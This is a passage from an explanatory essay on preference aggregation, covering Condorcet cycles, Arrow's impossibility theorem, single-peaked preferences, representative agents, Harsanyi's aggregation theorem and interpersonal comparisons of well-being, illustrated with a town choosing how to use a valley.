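If the cafeteria director asks her customers how to arrange the counter, they may disagree, and she will need a rule for combining their answers. Idealising the customers does not remove that need. Suppose a town owns an empty valley and could turn it into a park, a reservoir or housing. Three citizens, Amir, Beth and Carl, know everything relevant about each plan and have thought about it calmly. They rank the plans as follows:

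| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Park | Reservoir | Housing |
| Beth | Reservoir | Housing | Park |
| Carl | Housing | Park | Reservoir |

Amir and Carl prefer the park to the reservoir, Amir and Beth prefer the reservoir to housing, and Beth and Carl prefer housing to the park. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, so majority voting gives the town no consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

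The diner whose dessert preferences formed a cycle had reason to reconsider at least one of them, but Amir, Beth and Carl have no such reason, because each has a coherent ranking and none has missed a fact. Amir cares most about wildlife, Beth about the water supply and Carl about homes, and more information about the valley need not change that.

The town could vote on two of the plans and then put the winner against the third. But whichever plan it leaves out of the first vote will win the second, so the person who sets the order of voting decides what happens to the valley. A theory that defines what a group prefers should cover such cases, even though they may be uncommon. If we picked three people's rankings of three options at random, without ties, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations would produce a cycle.

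### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one aggregation rule. In work published in 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings into a group ranking without comparable faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in what is now their standard form:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of complete and transitive individual rankings.
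- **Social ordering.** The result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is nobody whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

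Arrow proved that when a finite group ranks three or more options, no rule for combining their rankings meets all five conditions. Majority voting meets every condition except social ordering. None of the conditions depends on where people's rankings come from, so the theorem applies to informed rankings as much as to uninformed ones.

One proof of Arrow's theorem uses the idea of a decisive group. A group is decisive if the rule puts one option above another whenever all the group's members prefer it, whatever anyone else wants. By the Pareto condition, the whole population is decisive. The proof shows that every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. Since the population is finite, repeating this step eventually leads to a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

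We first show that a group that prevails on one pair of options against everyone else's opposition is decisive on every pair. Suppose the rule ranks the park above housing whenever everyone in the group prefers the park and everyone else prefers housing. Let the group's members rank the park first, housing second and the reservoir third, and let everyone else put housing first and rank the other two however they like. The rule puts the park above housing by assumption, and housing above the reservoir because everyone prefers housing to the reservoir. Since the rule's ranking is transitive, it must also put the park above the reservoir, even if only the group's members prefer it. By independence, people's views about housing cannot affect this comparison, so the group is decisive for the park over the reservoir too. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.

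Now suppose that Amir and Beth together are decisive and that the rankings are those in the table. Both prefer the reservoir to housing, so the rule must put the reservoir above housing. If it also puts the park above housing, Amir has prevailed alone, since Beth and Carl prefer housing to the park. Amir is then decisive on every pair. If it does not put the park above housing, it must put the reservoir above the park. Only Beth prefers that, so she is decisive on every pair. Either way, one of them is a dictator. The same argument shrinks a larger decisive group if we divide the group in two, give one part Amir's ranking and the other Beth's, and give everyone outside it Carl's.

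### Which condition to give up

Each of the main escapes from the theorem gives up one of Arrow's conditions or changes the information that the rule may use.

| Escape | What it gives up | Result for the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Let ties be intransitive | Social ordering | All three plans may tie |
| Consider only rankings with a shared structure | Unrestricted domain | No result if these rankings lack the structure |
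| Award points for position | Independence | All three plans tie |
| Impose a fixed ranking | Weak Pareto | Whatever tradition says |
| Follow one person | Non-dictatorship | That person's ranking |
| Use grades or strengths of preference | The restriction to rankings | Depends on the grades or strengths |

James Buchanan criticised the social ordering condition for treating a group as though it were an individual. Perhaps there is no reason to expect a town's preferences to be transitive. Arrow replied that transitivity stops the final choice from depending on the order in which the group considers the options. Requiring only strict preferences, and not ties, to be transitive would achieve this too. But Allan Gibbard showed that if we keep Arrow's other conditions, only oligarchies meet this weaker requirement. In an oligarchy, a set of people prevail when they all agree, and each of them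 can stop the group from strictly preferring anything they oppose. If Amir, Beth and Carl are all oligarchs, no plan for the valley ranks above any other.

If we give up independence, we can use the points system that produced a joint ranking of desserts. With two points for first place and one for second, each plan for the valley gets three points. Now suppose Beth moves housing to the bottom of her ranking. The park gets four points, the reservoir three and housing two. The park now ranks above the reservoir, although Beth still prefers the reservoir to the park and nobody else has changed their ranking.

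People often complain that voters can exploit points systems by ranking a strong rival last. When Jean-Charles de Borda heard this complaint about the system he had proposed, he is said to have replied indignantly that it was for honest people. The complaint has less force against a theory of idealised preferences, because the theory uses the rankings people would have rather than the ballots they would cast. Someone who holds such a theory therefore has one less reason to insist on independence.

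Giving up the Pareto condition would allow a town to build houses that every citizen opposed, though Sen argued that even this condition can conflict with personal liberty. Hardly anyone wants to give up non-dictatorship, but an Arrovian dictator need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Zelig, a conformist on a committee of three who always adopts the preferences of whoever is next to him. He counts as a dictator because he always has an ally and so is always in the majority. Arrow's full set of conditions excludes this case because the rule must also work when Zelig disagrees with everyone.

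Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed that people could grade the options instead of ranking them. Suppose Amir calls the park excellent, the reservoir good and housing poor. Beth calls the reservoir excellent, housing acceptable and the park poor. Carl calls housing good, the park acceptable and the reservoir terrible. If we take the middle grade for each plan, the reservoir is good and the other two are acceptable, so the reservoir comes first. This method satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions that refer to grades. But it relies on Amir and Carl meaning roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards may differ without limit, an impossibility result like Arrow's applies again. Using strengths of preference raises a similar problem, since it also requires comparisons between people.

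### What an unavailable option can reveal

A stronger argument against independence is that people's preferences about other options can show how much is at stake. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, borrow David Pearce's example of a choice between two outcomes for five children. Four of them would each have 1,001 toys in the first outcome and 1,000 in the second, and they prefer the first. The fifth is ill, and would die in the first outcome but recover in the second. If we knew only that four children prefer the first outcome and one prefers the second, we could not tell that siding with the majority would be monstrous.

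Peitler and Schlag represent each person's preferences by a cardinal utility function and keep strengthened versions of Arrow's conditions about rationality, unanimity and impartiality. They weaken his independence condition slightly, so that preferences about an unavailable option can affect the result, but only if that option is better or worse for someone than every other option. They prove that, when there are enough possible options, exactly one rule meets these conditions. It sets each person's worst possible option at 0 and best at 1, then adds up the utilities.

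They also obtain a unique rule by keeping independence and relaxing an assumption that Arrow left implicit, namely that the ranking of two options does not depend on what else is available. This second rule runs each person's scale from the worst available option to the best. The valley has fewer options than the uniqueness proofs require, but it shows how the two rules differ. Suppose the citizens' utilities for the available plans are:

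| | Park | Reservoir | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Beth | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Carl | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The reservoir wins if we consider only these plans. Now suppose the town could conceivably have put a waste dump in the valley, although nobody is proposing to. Amir thinks a dump would be as bad as housing, and Carl thinks it would be as bad as the reservoir. Beth, who lives downwind, thinks a dump would be ten times as far below the reservoir as the park is. On her scale, which now runs from the dump to the reservoir, the park scores 0.9 and housing 0.94. The totals become 2.4 for the park, 1.94 for housing and 1.9 for the reservoir, so the park wins.

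It seems reasonable to consider the dump if it shows that Beth could live happily with any of the three plans. But the result now depends on which options count as possible. If someone thinks of a worse outcome for Beth, her scale stretches further and her preferences among the real plans get even less weight. Full information would not settle how far to extend the list. The rule also assumes that the distance from worst to best is equally important for everyone, which is a substantial claim about how to compare people.

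### Whether idealising narrows disagreement

Idealised preferences might escape Arrow's theorem because some combinations of rankings would never arise among informed people. Arrow accepted that a rule need not cover cases that cannot occur. If everyone would agree with full information, as Michael Smith believes fully rational people would, there would be no conflicting rankings to combine. But the conditions that most preference theorists place on an idealised person do not guarantee agreement.

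Information can remove a cycle or create one. If Carl wanted housing only because he thought the town was short of homes, and he learned that hundreds stood empty, he might adopt Amir's ranking, giving that whole ranking a majority. Suppose instead that all three citizens first thought the valley flooded every winter, and so agreed on the reservoir, then the park, then housing. When they learned that it was dry, they might arrive at the rankings in the table, which produce the cycle.

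A theorist could object that Arrow asks for too much by requiring a rule that works whatever people prefer, when these citizens may have just one set of idealised rankings. Ian Little made a related objection in 1952. He saw no reason why a society's ranking after its members' tastes change should bear any particular relation to its ranking before. If we consider only one set of rankings, independence places no constraint on the result, because it compares the rule's results for different sets.

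This avoids Arrow's theorem, but it doesn't tell us how to rank the plans for the valley. In each pairwise comparison, two citizens prefer one plan and the third prefers the other. If the group's ranking of two plans depends only on how many people prefer each one, the three comparisons must be treated alike, which produces either a cycle or a three-way tie. Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved more general impossibility theorems for a single set of rankings, using the condition that two pairs of options must be treated alike if the same people favour each side.

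Paul Samuelson ridiculed that condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with Peter and Paul, who both want as much money as possible. Their preferences about taking money from Peter to give to Paul are the same whichever of them is rich, but the transfer is not equally good in both cases. Similarly, we might break the tie in the valley by pointing out that the town needs water more than it needs a park. Someone who thinks that only preferences make things good would find this harder, because she can count the need for water only through what people want, and so would have to appeal to how strongly they want it.

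### Disagreement along a single line

A majority can have a consistent ranking even when people disagree about which option is best. Suppose we place the plans for the valley on a line from least building to most, with the park first, then the reservoir, then housing. A person's preferences are single-peaked on this line if she has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction.

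Amir's ranking is single-peaked because his favourite is the park and he likes each step towards housing less. Beth's is too, because her favourite is in the middle and she likes the options on either side less. Carl's is not, because he likes housing best but prefers the park to the reservoir, even though the park is further from housing. Suppose he ranked the reservoir above the park instead.

 

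With that one change, all three rankings are single-peaked, although the citizens still have three different favourites. Beth and Carl prefer the reservoir to the park, Amir and Beth prefer the reservoir to housing, and Beth and Carl prefer housing to the park. The majority ranking therefore has the reservoir first, housing second and the park third, with no cycle.

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always produces a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd and everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line. The median voter's favourite has as many other voters' favourites to its left as to its right. In a vote between it and any option to its left, the median voter and everyone whose favourite lies further right will vote for the median voter's favourite, and they are a majority. The same happens with any option to the right, so the median voter's favourite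 beats every other option. If we remove it and repeat the argument with the remaining options, we get a complete ranking.

A cycle like the original one cannot arise when everyone's preferences are single-peaked, because nobody then ranks the middle of the three options last. But in the original table, Beth ranks the park last, Carl the reservoir and Amir housing, so no arrangement of the plans makes all three rankings single-peaked. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the same is true of any set of rankings with this pattern.

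### Nine deliberative polls

Some political theorists hope that discussion will make people's preferences single-peaked by helping them see what they disagree about. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with data from nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts or policy makers with competing views, and then answer the original questions again.

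The polls covered thirteen issues on which participants ranked three to five options. Most concerned electricity supply in Texas. The others were the Australian head of state, the British monarchy, and the airport and the sharing of property-tax revenue in New Haven. For each issue, List and colleagues found the line on which the largest share of participants had single-peaked preferences, and compared that share before and after deliberation. Some of their results were:

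| Issue | Options | Participants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Haven revenue sharing | 4 | 132 | 52% | 80% |
| Electricity policies (SWEPCO, a Texas utility) | 4 | 232 | 41% | 56% |
| Electricity goals (WTU, another utility) | 5 | 230 | 24% | 33% |
| New Haven airport | 3 | 132 | 77% | 81% |
| Australian head of state | 3 | 343 | 83% | 78% |
| British monarchy | 3 | 258 | 65% | 65% |

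Across all thirteen issues, the share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. It rose by 13 points on the ten issues that had received less public attention and barely changed on the three prominent ones (the airport, the Australian head of state and the monarchy). List and colleagues had predicted this difference because people had already discussed the prominent issues for years.

The participants did not generally come to agree about which option was best, and on nine of the thirteen issues agreement fell. In the SWEPCO poll, 103 of the 149 people who named a favourite policy at the start chose new wind or solar plants. Afterwards, only 65 of 224 did, while 115 chose conservation. Opinion was more divided than before, but a larger share of people's rankings fitted a single ordering of the options along a line.

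Learning seems to have contributed. On the ten issues with usable tests of factual knowledge, the share rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 points among those who knew less. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed revenue sharing first. Most of the change on revenue sharing came while each half was discussing it, so the briefing materials and the passing of time are less likely to explain the result.

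The study gives some support to the idea that better-informed people would disagree in a more orderly way, but it does not show that deliberation removed any cycles, because on all thirteen issues some option was already unbeaten in pairwise votes before the weekend began. The percentages are also easy to misread. When nobody is indifferent between options, at least two-thirds of any group will have single-peaked preferences on some line through three options. Amir, Beth and Carl reach two-thirds, yet their preferences form a cycle. The British figure of 65 per cent, which did not rise over the weekend of discussion, is therefore close to the minimum.

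We also can't assume that the trend would continue until everyone was fully informed. In a weekend, people may learn that cheap electricity is often dirty and clean electricity is often expensive, and arrange the options accordingly. With more time, they might also learn how each option affects jobs, landscapes and the risk of power cuts. Someone who cares about all of these may have no reason to rank the options along one line. Carl wants homes and, failing that, would rather keep the valley dry, so his ranking is not a sign of confusion. Preferences can become single-peaked because people come to agree on which consideration matters and where each option falls on it, but List and colleagues point out that this agreement is not necessary. People might instead adopt the rankings of politicians they identify with, and those rankings may already fit a single line. Idealised people seem less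 likely to do this, because they are supposed to form their preferences from the facts.

### Treating a group as one consumer

Economists often avoid combining rankings by treating a group as one shopper, called a representative agent, who has a single set of preferences and buys whatever the group buys in total. Macroeconomists use this device because one shopper is much easier to model than millions. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that it is usually unjustified.

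Suppose one household spends 10p of every extra pound on bread and another spends 30p. If £100 moves from the first household to the second, their joint spending on bread rises by £20, though their joint income and the prices are the same. No single shopper with fixed preferences would behave like this. W. M. Gorman showed in 1953 that joint spending will depend on how income is divided unless, at any given prices, all the households spend an extra pound in the same way, however rich or poor they are. They may still differ in what they buy with the rest of their money. Real households are very unlikely to meet this condition, since a poor family may spend an extra pound on food and a rich one on wine.

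Without restrictions of this kind, a group of shoppers can behave inconsistently even if each member is consistent. The group may buy one combination of goods when it could have afforded another, and later buy the other when it could have afforded the first. Kirman notes that results by Hugo Sonnenschein and Gérard Debreu show that this can happen even if every member meets the textbook standards of rationality. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that a representative agent whose preferences have the same structure as the group's exists only under strong restrictions on individual utility functions.

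Samuelson took a different route in 1956, when he asked under what conditions a community could have indifference curves, which join combinations of goods that a person likes equally. His model was a family that shares its income according to an agreed view of how much each member's needs matter. If the family adjusts the shares whenever prices change, it will shop as though it were one person. Jerison (2023) states the general result in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*. If the distribution of income is always optimal by a planner's standards, the group's total demand is that of a single "representative" consumer with the planner's preferences. But those preferences already depend on how the planner weighs one member's gain against another's, so they cannot be the basis for choosing the weights.

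### A representative whom everyone disagrees with

Even when a group's purchases are consistent with a single set of preferences, those preferences may conflict with what every member wants. Suppose Ada thinks a loaf of bread is worth two bottles of milk, and Ben thinks a bottle of milk is worth two loaves. Over three months, they shop as follows:

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
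| Price of a loaf | £1 | £3 | £2 |
| Price of a bottle | £2 | £2 | £1 |
| Ada's income | £3 | £12 | £13 |
| Ada buys | 3 loaves | 4 loaves | 6 loaves, 1 bottle |
| Ben's income | £7 | £8 | £1 |
| Ben buys | 3 loaves, 2 bottles | 4 bottles | 1 bottle |
| Total | 6 loaves, 2 bottles | 4 loaves, 4 bottles | 6 loaves, 2 bottles |

An economist who sees only the pair's totals wants to know whether they prefer six loaves and two bottles or four of each. In March they spent all £14 they had on six loaves and two bottles, although four of each would have cost only £12. A single shopper who did this would prefer six loaves and two bottles. The other months don't contradict this, because the pair couldn't afford the alternative. In January they had £10 and four of each would have cost £12, and in February they had £20 and six loaves and two bottles would have cost £22. One shopper with ordinary preferences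 could therefore have made all three choices.

The representative agent therefore prefers January's total to February's. But Ada had three loaves in January and four in February, so she prefers February. Ben had three loaves and two bottles in January, which he values as highly as three and a half bottles. He had four bottles in February, so he prefers February too.

The conflict arises because the representative's preference comes from March, when Ada had nearly all the money and spent most of it on bread. The totals for January and March are the same, so this preference does not distinguish between them, although the two months were very different for Ben. Such a conflict can also arise without redistribution. In the first numerical example of one, which Michael Jerison published in 1984 and Kirman describes, the two people's shares of total income never change.

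How much this matters in practice is less clear. Jerison (2006), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, gives an example in which the price of one good doubles and the actual consumers need 56 per cent more income than their representative does to compensate for the increase. But conflicts this large require a Giffen good, which the representative buys more of when its price rises, and such goods are rare. Jerison expects the conflicts to be small in most macroeconomic models. A representative agent may therefore be a tolerable way to predict what a group will buy but a poor guide to what is good for its members. Asking Ada and Ben, who agree with each other, would correct the representative's ranking of January and February, but idealising their preferences would not, since they already know what bread and milk are like.

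## Adding up preferences and comparing people

Ada and Ben agreed about which month was better, so nobody had to decide whose preference mattered more. Most policies help some people and harm others, and each person's ranking of the options does not show how much they stand to gain or lose. Utilitarians therefore add up utilities. This avoids Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that use only rankings, but it requires some way of comparing one person's utilities with another's.

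### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, Harsanyi gave an argument for adding that does not assume utilitarianism. His aggregation theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. We can then assign her a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility, as with the diner's ticket for ice cream or cake.
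- Society's ranking of the same lotteries satisfies these axioms too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

We can see why with two people, Ann and Ben. Suppose one outcome gives both of them a utility of 0, a second gives Ann 1 and Ben 0, and a third gives Ann 0 and Ben 1. Set society's utility for the first outcome at 0, and call its utilities for the other two *a* and *b*. Now compare a picnic that would give Ann 0.5 and Ben 0.3 with a lottery that has a 50 per cent chance of the second outcome, a 30 per cent chance of the third and a 20 per cent chance of the first. The lottery gives Ann an average of 0.5 and Ben an average of 0.3, so both are indifferent between it and the picnic. Society must be indifferent too. Since society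 follows expected utility theory, its utility for the lottery is 0.5*a* + 0.3*b*, and its utility for the picnic must be the same.

No lottery over these three outcomes matches a concert that gives Ann 1 and Ben 0.6, because the chances would add up to more than 100 per cent. But a lottery with equal chances of the concert and the first outcome gives them 0.5 and 0.3, just as the picnic does. Half of the concert's social utility is therefore 0.5*a* + 0.3*b*, so its full social utility is *a* + 0.6*b*. Similar steps cover negative utilities and larger groups.

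The premises do not make *a* and *b* equal, or even positive. A society that always preferred what was worse for Ann could satisfy all three. To rule this out, we can add that society prefers an option whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. (The theorem also takes for granted that everyone agrees about the probabilities.)

The economist Peter Diamond questioned the second premise. Suppose Ann and Ben need a kidney equally badly and the hospital has only one. If society is indifferent about which of them gets it, expected utility theory requires society to be indifferent between giving Ann the kidney outright and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that getting the kidney after a fair draw is a different outcome from getting it through favouritism. But if Ann and Ben care only about who gets the kidney, they are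 indifferent between those two outcomes. A society that values the fair draw for its own sake is not, so it violates the third premise, which requires society to be indifferent whenever all its members are.

### What the numbers measure

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, which applies even if all the premises are true. The numbers in the theorem represent people's preferences among lotteries, and they need not measure how well off anyone is. Suppose that a person's welfare is the square of her utility:

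| | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 81 | 1 | 82 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Second plan | 36 | 36 | 72 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

A society that adds up utilities chooses the second plan, but a utilitarian who wants the greatest total welfare chooses the first. Harsanyi's premises require society to rank the plans by a sum of utilities, but they do not show that this sum is the total welfare that a utilitarian cares about.

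Utility and welfare might differ because of people's attitudes to risk. The diner who was indifferent between pie and an 80 per cent chance of ice cream may like pie nearly as much as ice cream, or she may like it only half as much and hate gambling. Her choices among lotteries would be the same either way. Philippe Mongin describes a classic form of this worry, which is that nothing in people's preferences gives us a reason to choose the particular numbers that von Neumann and Morgenstern's method provides.

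Someone who thinks that only preferences make things good can reply that some attitude of the diner's must determine how much better one dessert is for her than another. Her preferences among lotteries are an obvious candidate, since they require her to weigh one such difference against another. If there is no further fact about how much she likes pie, the numbers derived from these preferences cannot be inaccurate. But the diner may be able to say that pie is about halfway between cake and ice cream for her, and it is not obvious why her attitude to gambling should override that judgement.

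### Ann, Ben and the missing unit

Suppose that the numbers do measure the relative sizes of each person's own gains and losses. We still need to compare Ann's with Ben's. They must choose between options *x* and *y*, and their utilities are as follows:

| | Ann | Ben | Total | Ben, doubled | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *y* | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At first *x* wins by 1 to 0.6. But the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so we can double Ben's numbers without changing anything about his preferences, including his preferences among lotteries. Now *y* wins by 1.2 to 1.

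Harsanyi's theorem does not solve this problem. If we double Ben's utilities and halve his weight, the total stays the same, so his weight has no meaning until we choose his unit. The theorem shows that a society that meets its conditions behaves as though it had some rate of exchange between Ann's utility and Ben's, but not what that rate should be. Idealising their preferences does not help, because the unit of Ben's utilities would still be arbitrary if he were fully informed.

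Greaves and Lederman distinguish two kinds of comparison. A unit comparison concerns gains and losses. If Donald gives $5 towards a mosquito net, he loses far less than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain. A level comparison concerns how well off people are, as when we say that we are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome. Adding up gains requires only unit comparisons, since adding 10 to all of Ben's numbers would raise both totals equally. A rule that favoured the worst off would need level comparisons.

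If cost-benefit analysts count a pound as the same gain for everyone, they are still choosing a unit for comparing people's gains, and it is a bad one. An extra £100 might pay a poor woman's heating bill for a month, while a rich man might not notice it.

### Giving everyone the same range

A common proposal, which both of Peitler and Schlag's rules follow, is to set each person's utility at 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. If *x* and *y* are the only options, Ben's utility for *y* becomes 1, and the two options tie. With only two options, everyone who isn't indifferent gains or loses 1, so the method just counts how many people prefer each option. The four children who each wanted one more toy would therefore outweigh the child who would die.

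Adding more options reduces this problem but introduces a choice between ways of equalising people's scales. In their work on comparing moral theories, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord proposed equalising the variance of the numbers. Suppose we add a third option, *z*, and Ann's utilities for *x*, *z* and *y* are 1, 0.5 and 0, while Ben's are 0, 0 and 1. Their ranges are already equal, so *x* and *y* tie with a total utility of 1 each. If we rescale the numbers so that each person's standard deviation is 1, Ann's preference for *x* over *y* is worth 2.45 and Ben's preference for *y* over *x* is worth 2.12, so *x* wins although nobody's preferences have changed.

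Greaves and Lederman mention a simpler version that uses only positions in each person's ranking. It treats two people as equally well off if each has, say, the option fourth from the bottom. This makes the comparison depend on how finely we divide the options. If Ben distinguishes twenty kinds of park that Ann regards as the same, a move from his least preferred kind to his most preferred will count as an enormous gain.

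Scaling everyone's preferences to the same range could be a fair way to give each person the same influence, like one person, one vote. But that is an ethical reason to use the procedure, not evidence that everyone's best and worst options are equally far apart in welfare. Some people would be reasonably content with any of the options, while others would be overjoyed by one and miserable with another.

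### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's other argument, which he first gave in 1953, asks an observer to imagine an equal chance of being each member of society. She would have that person's tastes as well as their circumstances, so when she imagines being Ben, she considers what life is like for someone who wants what Ben wants. If she follows expected utility theory, she will prefer the policy that gives her the highest average utility across all these positions. (Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they were, but gave them different information and reached a different conclusion.)

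The observer does not take over Ann's and Ben's separate utility functions, with their arbitrary units. She has a single function of her own that covers being Ann and being Ben. Doubling it would double every number, so the ranking would stay the same. This solves the problem of the missing unit as long as we can say what her function is. But two observers might differ:

| | Ann in *x* | Ann in *y* | Ben in *x* | Ben in *y* | Average for *x* | Average for *y* |
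|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First observer | 100 | 60 | 20 | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Second observer | 100 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 45 |

Both observers accept that *x* is better for Ann and *y* is better for Ben. The first thinks that Ben has slightly more at stake (50 against 40), and so favours *y*. The second thinks that Ann has twice as much at stake (60 against 30), and so favours *x*. Mongin finds that variants of Harsanyi's argument lead to sums that depend on the observer in this way, and so fall short of utilitarianism.

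### Causes and objects of preference

The observer's attitudes are extended preferences, meaning preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Suppose Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Makena may also prefer being herself and eating meat to being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, and eating fish.

This may seem to make no sense, since Makena could not possibly be Laurence. Greaves and Lederman compare it with a case from David Lewis, in which a madman called Heimson believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson would express this belief by saying "I am Hume", and he can hold it without believing that Heimson is Hume. We need an account of such beliefs anyway, and the same account should cover Makena's preference. She can have that preference while knowing who she is, because people can want what they know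 to be impossible or untrue. A patient who knows that she will not recover, for example, can still prefer to be well.

Harsanyi thought that everyone's extended preferences would be the same if we described the alternatives fully enough. Suppose one man would rather have an adventurous life and a taste for adventure, and another would rather have a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Harsanyi proposed to include whatever caused this difference, in their genes or upbringing, in the description of each life. Since the same psychological laws apply to everyone, he concluded that both men would then rank the two lives alike.

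Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this is a mistake. He imagines someone whose preferences between comfort and excitement depend on age, and represents them with this function, where *c* is comfort, *e* is excitement and *t* is age in years:

U = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*

With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U rises as the person gets older. It doesn't follow that this person likes getting older. If we multiply U by 100/*t*, we get another function, V, which ranks every mixture of comfort and excitement in the same way at any given age. But V falls as the person gets older:

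| Age | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.77 | 18.85 |
| 60 | 3.93 | 6.55 |

U and V represent the same preferences at each age, so we cannot infer from either trend whether the person would rather be 20 or 60. Age affects the person's preferences here, but neither function represents a preference about age. People do have preferences about their age, which we would have to find out separately.

Harsanyi's psychological laws may give us one function that predicts what anyone would prefer, given everything that has influenced them. But this function gives a separate ranking for each set of influences and does not combine these rankings into one that everyone shares.

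Broome uses himself as an example. He would rather be an academic with an academic's character, even on an academic's pay, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's character. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. He prefers the academic's life because he cares about knowledge now, though he knows he would care less about it if he were a financial adviser. Describing the causes of each person's values in more detail would not make the two agree.

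In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) argues against ordinalism, the view that all our information about people's well-being must come from their preferences. He concludes that ordinalism rules out comparisons of well-being between people, and that this is a good reason to reject it, since he does not doubt that one person can be better off than another. An ordinalist could instead accept that nobody is ever better off than anybody else, but few people who have visited a children's hospital could believe that.

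### Three versions of the theory

Matthew Adler tries to save extended preferences by revising them. The spectator in his *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* relies on concern for other people and need not imagine becoming them. According to Greaves and Lederman, Adler also treats the spectator's comparisons between people as judgements. On this reading, when Makena compares herself with Laurence, she judges that she is better off eating meat than he is eating fish.

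This makes sense of the comparison, but Greaves and Lederman object that it abandons the original project, which was to explain who is better off in terms of what people prefer. If Makena's attitude is a belief about who is better off, something else has to make the belief true. It is hard to believe that being better off just consists in being judged better off, in the way that people are perhaps cool if enough others think they are.

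They therefore treat extended preferences as real preferences and ask how a theory could use them. The theory should respect each person's ranking of their own possible lives, since this was the point of basing well-being on preferences. It should also respect any extended preference that everyone shares. These requirements can conflict. Suppose that Olga, an academic, and Neil, a banker, would each prefer a new railway to be built. Everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Olga without the railway than Neil with it, and would rather be Neil without the railway than Olga with it. We then have to conclude that:

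1. Olga is better off with the railway than without it, because she prefers it.
2. Olga without the railway is better off than Neil with it, because everyone agrees.
3. Neil is better off with the railway than without it, because he prefers it.
4. Neil without the railway is better off than Olga with it, because everyone agrees.

This is a cycle. If Olga's preferences are transitive, it can arise only because she would rather be Neil without the railway than Neil with it, although Neil wants the railway. Neil has the same sort of preference about her life. Harsanyi's principle of acceptance rules this out by requiring everyone to adopt Neil's ranking of the lives Neil might lead. Greaves and Lederman argue that the theory has three options, depending on what it says about this principle.

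The first option is to keep the usual conditions of full information and coherence. These do not guarantee acceptance. Olga may think so little of banking that, if she had to have a banker's tastes, she would rather be an academic with those tastes unsatisfied than a banker with them satisfied. She has made no factual mistake, and her preferences are consistent. But if preferences like hers help to determine how well off Neil is, the theory may conflict with Neil's own judgement about his life.

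The second option is to require that an idealised person's preferences never conflict with the facts about who is better off. If the theory lets Neil's preferences about his own life settle those facts, Olga must accept them. But the requirement also means that whenever two idealised people have opposite preferences between two lives, neither life can be better than the other, and the two can't be equally good. In a country of millions, somebody will probably think that education makes a life worse, even with full information. One such person is enough to prevent an educated life from being better than an otherwise similar uneducated one, so the theory would allow very few comparisons between people.

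If a theorist replied that near-unanimous agreement should be enough, the few who disagree would have preferences that conflicted with the facts. The theorist would then have to drop the requirement or call those people irrational.

The third option is to call them irrational, by requiring everyone's idealised preferences to match the facts exactly. Everyone then has the same extended preferences, as Harsanyi hoped, but the explanation is circular. Neil's preferences are rational because they match the facts about who is better off, and those facts consist in what rational people prefer. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, then defining rational people as those with true mathematical beliefs. Neil's idealised preferences could also depend on whether Olga exists, since he would have to agree with her if she did.

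This argument seems to succeed against extended preferences, but not against every way a preference theorist might compare people. Greaves and Lederman suggest that there may be basic facts about how strongly people want things. We say that one child wants another scoop of ice cream more than her brother does, and we seem to know what we mean. We judge this partly by how hard each child tries to get it and how upset each is without it. These signs are unreliable, since some children make more fuss than others, but calling them unreliable assumes that there is a fact about which child wants it more. A preference theorist who accepts such facts would have to give up the claim that a person's welfare depends only on how she ranks her options.

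### An artist who becomes a banker

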